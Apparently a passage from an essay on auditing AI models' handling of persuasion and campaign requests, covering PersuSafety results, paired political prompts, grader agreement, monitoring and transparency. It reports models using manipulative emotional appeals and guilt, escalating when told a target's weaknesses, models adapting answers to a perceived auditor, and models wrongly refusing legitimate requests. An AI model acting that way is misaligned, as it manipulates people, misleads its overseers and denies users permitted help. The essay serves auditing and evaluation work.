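A model that refuses the worst requests may still behave badly once it accepts a job. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersuSafety, a test with 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 neutral ones. One model tried to persuade another for up to 15 turns. Most of the eight models tested did not consistently refuse the unethical tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them, while Mistral-7B accepted most.

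But Claude 3.5 Sonnet used unethical tactics heavily on the tasks it did accept. The comparison with other models isn't entirely fair, because Liu and colleagues scored each model's tactics only on the tasks it hadn't refused, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted a smaller and perhaps unusual set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the tactics. Still, refusal rates alone would have made it look like the safest model.

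Knowing the target's weaknesses made the models more manipulative even when the goal was neutral. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's use of manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 with this information, and its use of guilt rose from 0.70 to 1.28. These models are old and no humans took part, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the method is worth reusing on current models. An auditor could ask for the same burglary letter twice, once with a plain address list and once with the same list plus the column that reads "lives alone, nervous", and check whether the second letter is more frightening.

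### Swapping the cause and keeping the technique

An auditor can check for equal treatment by keeping the technique fixed and swapping the cause, party or sponsor. Anthropic does this for political views in general, with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides of 150 topics. A Claude model grades whether both sides get answers of similar depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

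A test for campaigns could use pairs like those in the training examples, but it should cover new subjects, and each pair should contain an acceptable version and an unacceptable one.

| Technique | What the auditor swaps | Acceptable form | Unacceptable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | For or against a ballot measure | Gives the real burglary figures | Invents a crime wave |
| Social proof | A left-wing or right-wing candidate | Quotes a real poll | Invents fifty supporters |
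| Scarcity | A charity shop or a luxury brand | Three coats are left | Three hundred are left |
| Social norms | A health department or a drug company | 85% of parents vaccinate | 45% do, but the leaflet says "most" |

A model that applies the line fairly should help fully with both versions in the acceptable column and decline or correct both in the unacceptable one. The auditor should supply the facts and make them equally strong for each side. Otherwise, one letter might be weaker only because the evidence for its cause is weaker. Invented towns and ballot measures make this easier, but some pairs need real parties because a model is unlikely to be biased against an invented one.

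Suppose the auditor runs 200 acceptable pairs. The model writes both letters in 180 pairs and neither in six. In the other 14 it helps only one side, the left in 11 and the right in three. If the model had no bias, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. That is a reason to run more pairs before concluding that the model is biased. The overall rates, 95.5% for the left and 91.5% for the right, don't show that the evidence comes from only 14 pairs.

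The auditor should then compare the letters themselves. Readers who don't know the purpose of the test can rate how convincing each letter is, and a checker can count its facts and unrequested caveats. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were considerably more persuasive when arguing for policies, which was the Democratic position, than when arguing against them. The policies or the participants may explain some of that gap, so a difference in persuasive effect doesn't prove that a model tried harder for one side.

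*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that tests of political bias partly measure how a model adapts to the person it thinks is questioning it. An auditor should therefore send each request with no introduction, then repeat it as an apparent supporter of each side in turn.

### Disagreement among graders

People can agree closely on whether a model did what the user asked. In Li and colleagues' study, two team members labelled 100 answers as full, partial or no compliance, judging what the model delivered even if it had said it was refusing. They agreed on every answer, and a model judge matched the final labels 95% of the time. People agree much less on whether a borderline sentence is manipulative, as the labellers in Google DeepMind's study showed.

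Auditors can avoid some of this disagreement by asking narrower questions. "Does the page give a stock number that the owner didn't supply?" will get more consistent answers than "Is the page manipulative?" Where a question can't be narrowed, such as whether a photograph of a sick child is too frightening, the auditor should report how the graders split. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises test prompts such as one asking whether a model can provide persuasive phone scripts for a campaign. A model might answer only "yes", which gives the campaigner nothing to read out. A better prompt would ask for the script and include enough detail to write it.

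Model judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of answers, but they make mistakes. The judge in *InfoOps Bench* agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that spreads 9% of claims from one that spreads 91%, but not to measure a 1% failure rate, because the judge errs far more often than that. When Rhodes and Singer replaced their judge with two others, one model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. Small differences between scores from different judges therefore mean very little.

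A judge can also apply a rule too literally. Ahmed and colleagues found judges marking down models that explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's rule called for generic advice and a disclaimer. In a campaign audit, a judge given a rule against fear might fail an accurate leaflet about a measles outbreak. To catch such errors, Guo and Wolfe wrote sample answers, had people label them and compared the judge's verdicts with the labels. When a verdict didn't match, they looked into whether the rubric, the judge or the human label was wrong. Auditors of campaign requests should do the same, and use judges from more than one company, because a developer's model may miss the same problems as the model it grades.

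### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't anticipate everything users will try. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for signs of rule-breaking and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. These checks can miss things too, as the Kenyan tweets showed.

Monitoring is better at finding harmful help than wrong refusals. A fake network leaves accounts and posts that investigators can find. A charity that is refused help with a letter may just leave without reporting it. The company should therefore review a random sample of refusals, as well as suspicious cases where the model helped.

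Both kinds of review raise privacy problems. Campaign requests can reveal a user's politics, a party's unpublished plans or the health of people on a mailing list. A company can limit the harm by screening requests with software first, removing names before staff read anything, and deleting the samples after a set time. It can then publish totals without publishing any individual request. Never reading requests would protect users more, but then nobody would spot a network of fake accounts.

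An outside auditor could run some checks without private data by opening ordinary accounts and sending the same set of requests every week. Regular checks matter because companies keep changing their products. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model).

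The auditor also has to test the version that people use. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests of all kinds, the model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of them without a system prompt and 99.53% with the system prompt from Anthropic's own app. The rate may be different for a shop owner who uses the same model through a marketing company's software, because that company writes its own system prompt.

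### What outside auditors need to see

Chan proposes that developers report a test result for every behaviour in their specification or explain why there isn't one. Chan also proposes that they publish results gathered after release, describe serious violations and how they responded, and explain their processes, such as whether a particular employee is responsible for making sure the model follows the specification.

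For campaign requests, an auditor would need not only a percentage but also the prompts, the full answers, the graders' instructions and the number of answers left out of the score, with separate results for each party and type of sponsor. Ahmed and colleagues published their prompts, answers and judgments, which lets others check their work but also lets developers train on the test. An auditor could publish most of her prompts and keep the rest private. Quelle and colleagues avoid this problem by using new claims each week.

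Developers will have good reasons to withhold some information. Chan notes that training methods are commercially valuable and that a list of what a company monitors could help people evade detection. A trusted auditor could see more than the public does, but outsiders would then have to take the auditor's word for part of the result.

The law requires only some of these checks. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers submit their specifications to the AI Office and may also have to document how well their models follow the parts about systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. A false stock count on a coat page almost certainly isn't a systemic risk, so a developer could satisfy the code without testing whether its model writes false stock counts.

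Chan also warns that pressure to publish good scores could make specifications worse, because a developer may leave out the rules its models often break or word them vaguely. A company that promises only to "respect audiences" can more easily report 98% compliance than one that promises never to invent a customer, so auditors should compare the rules before they compare the scores.
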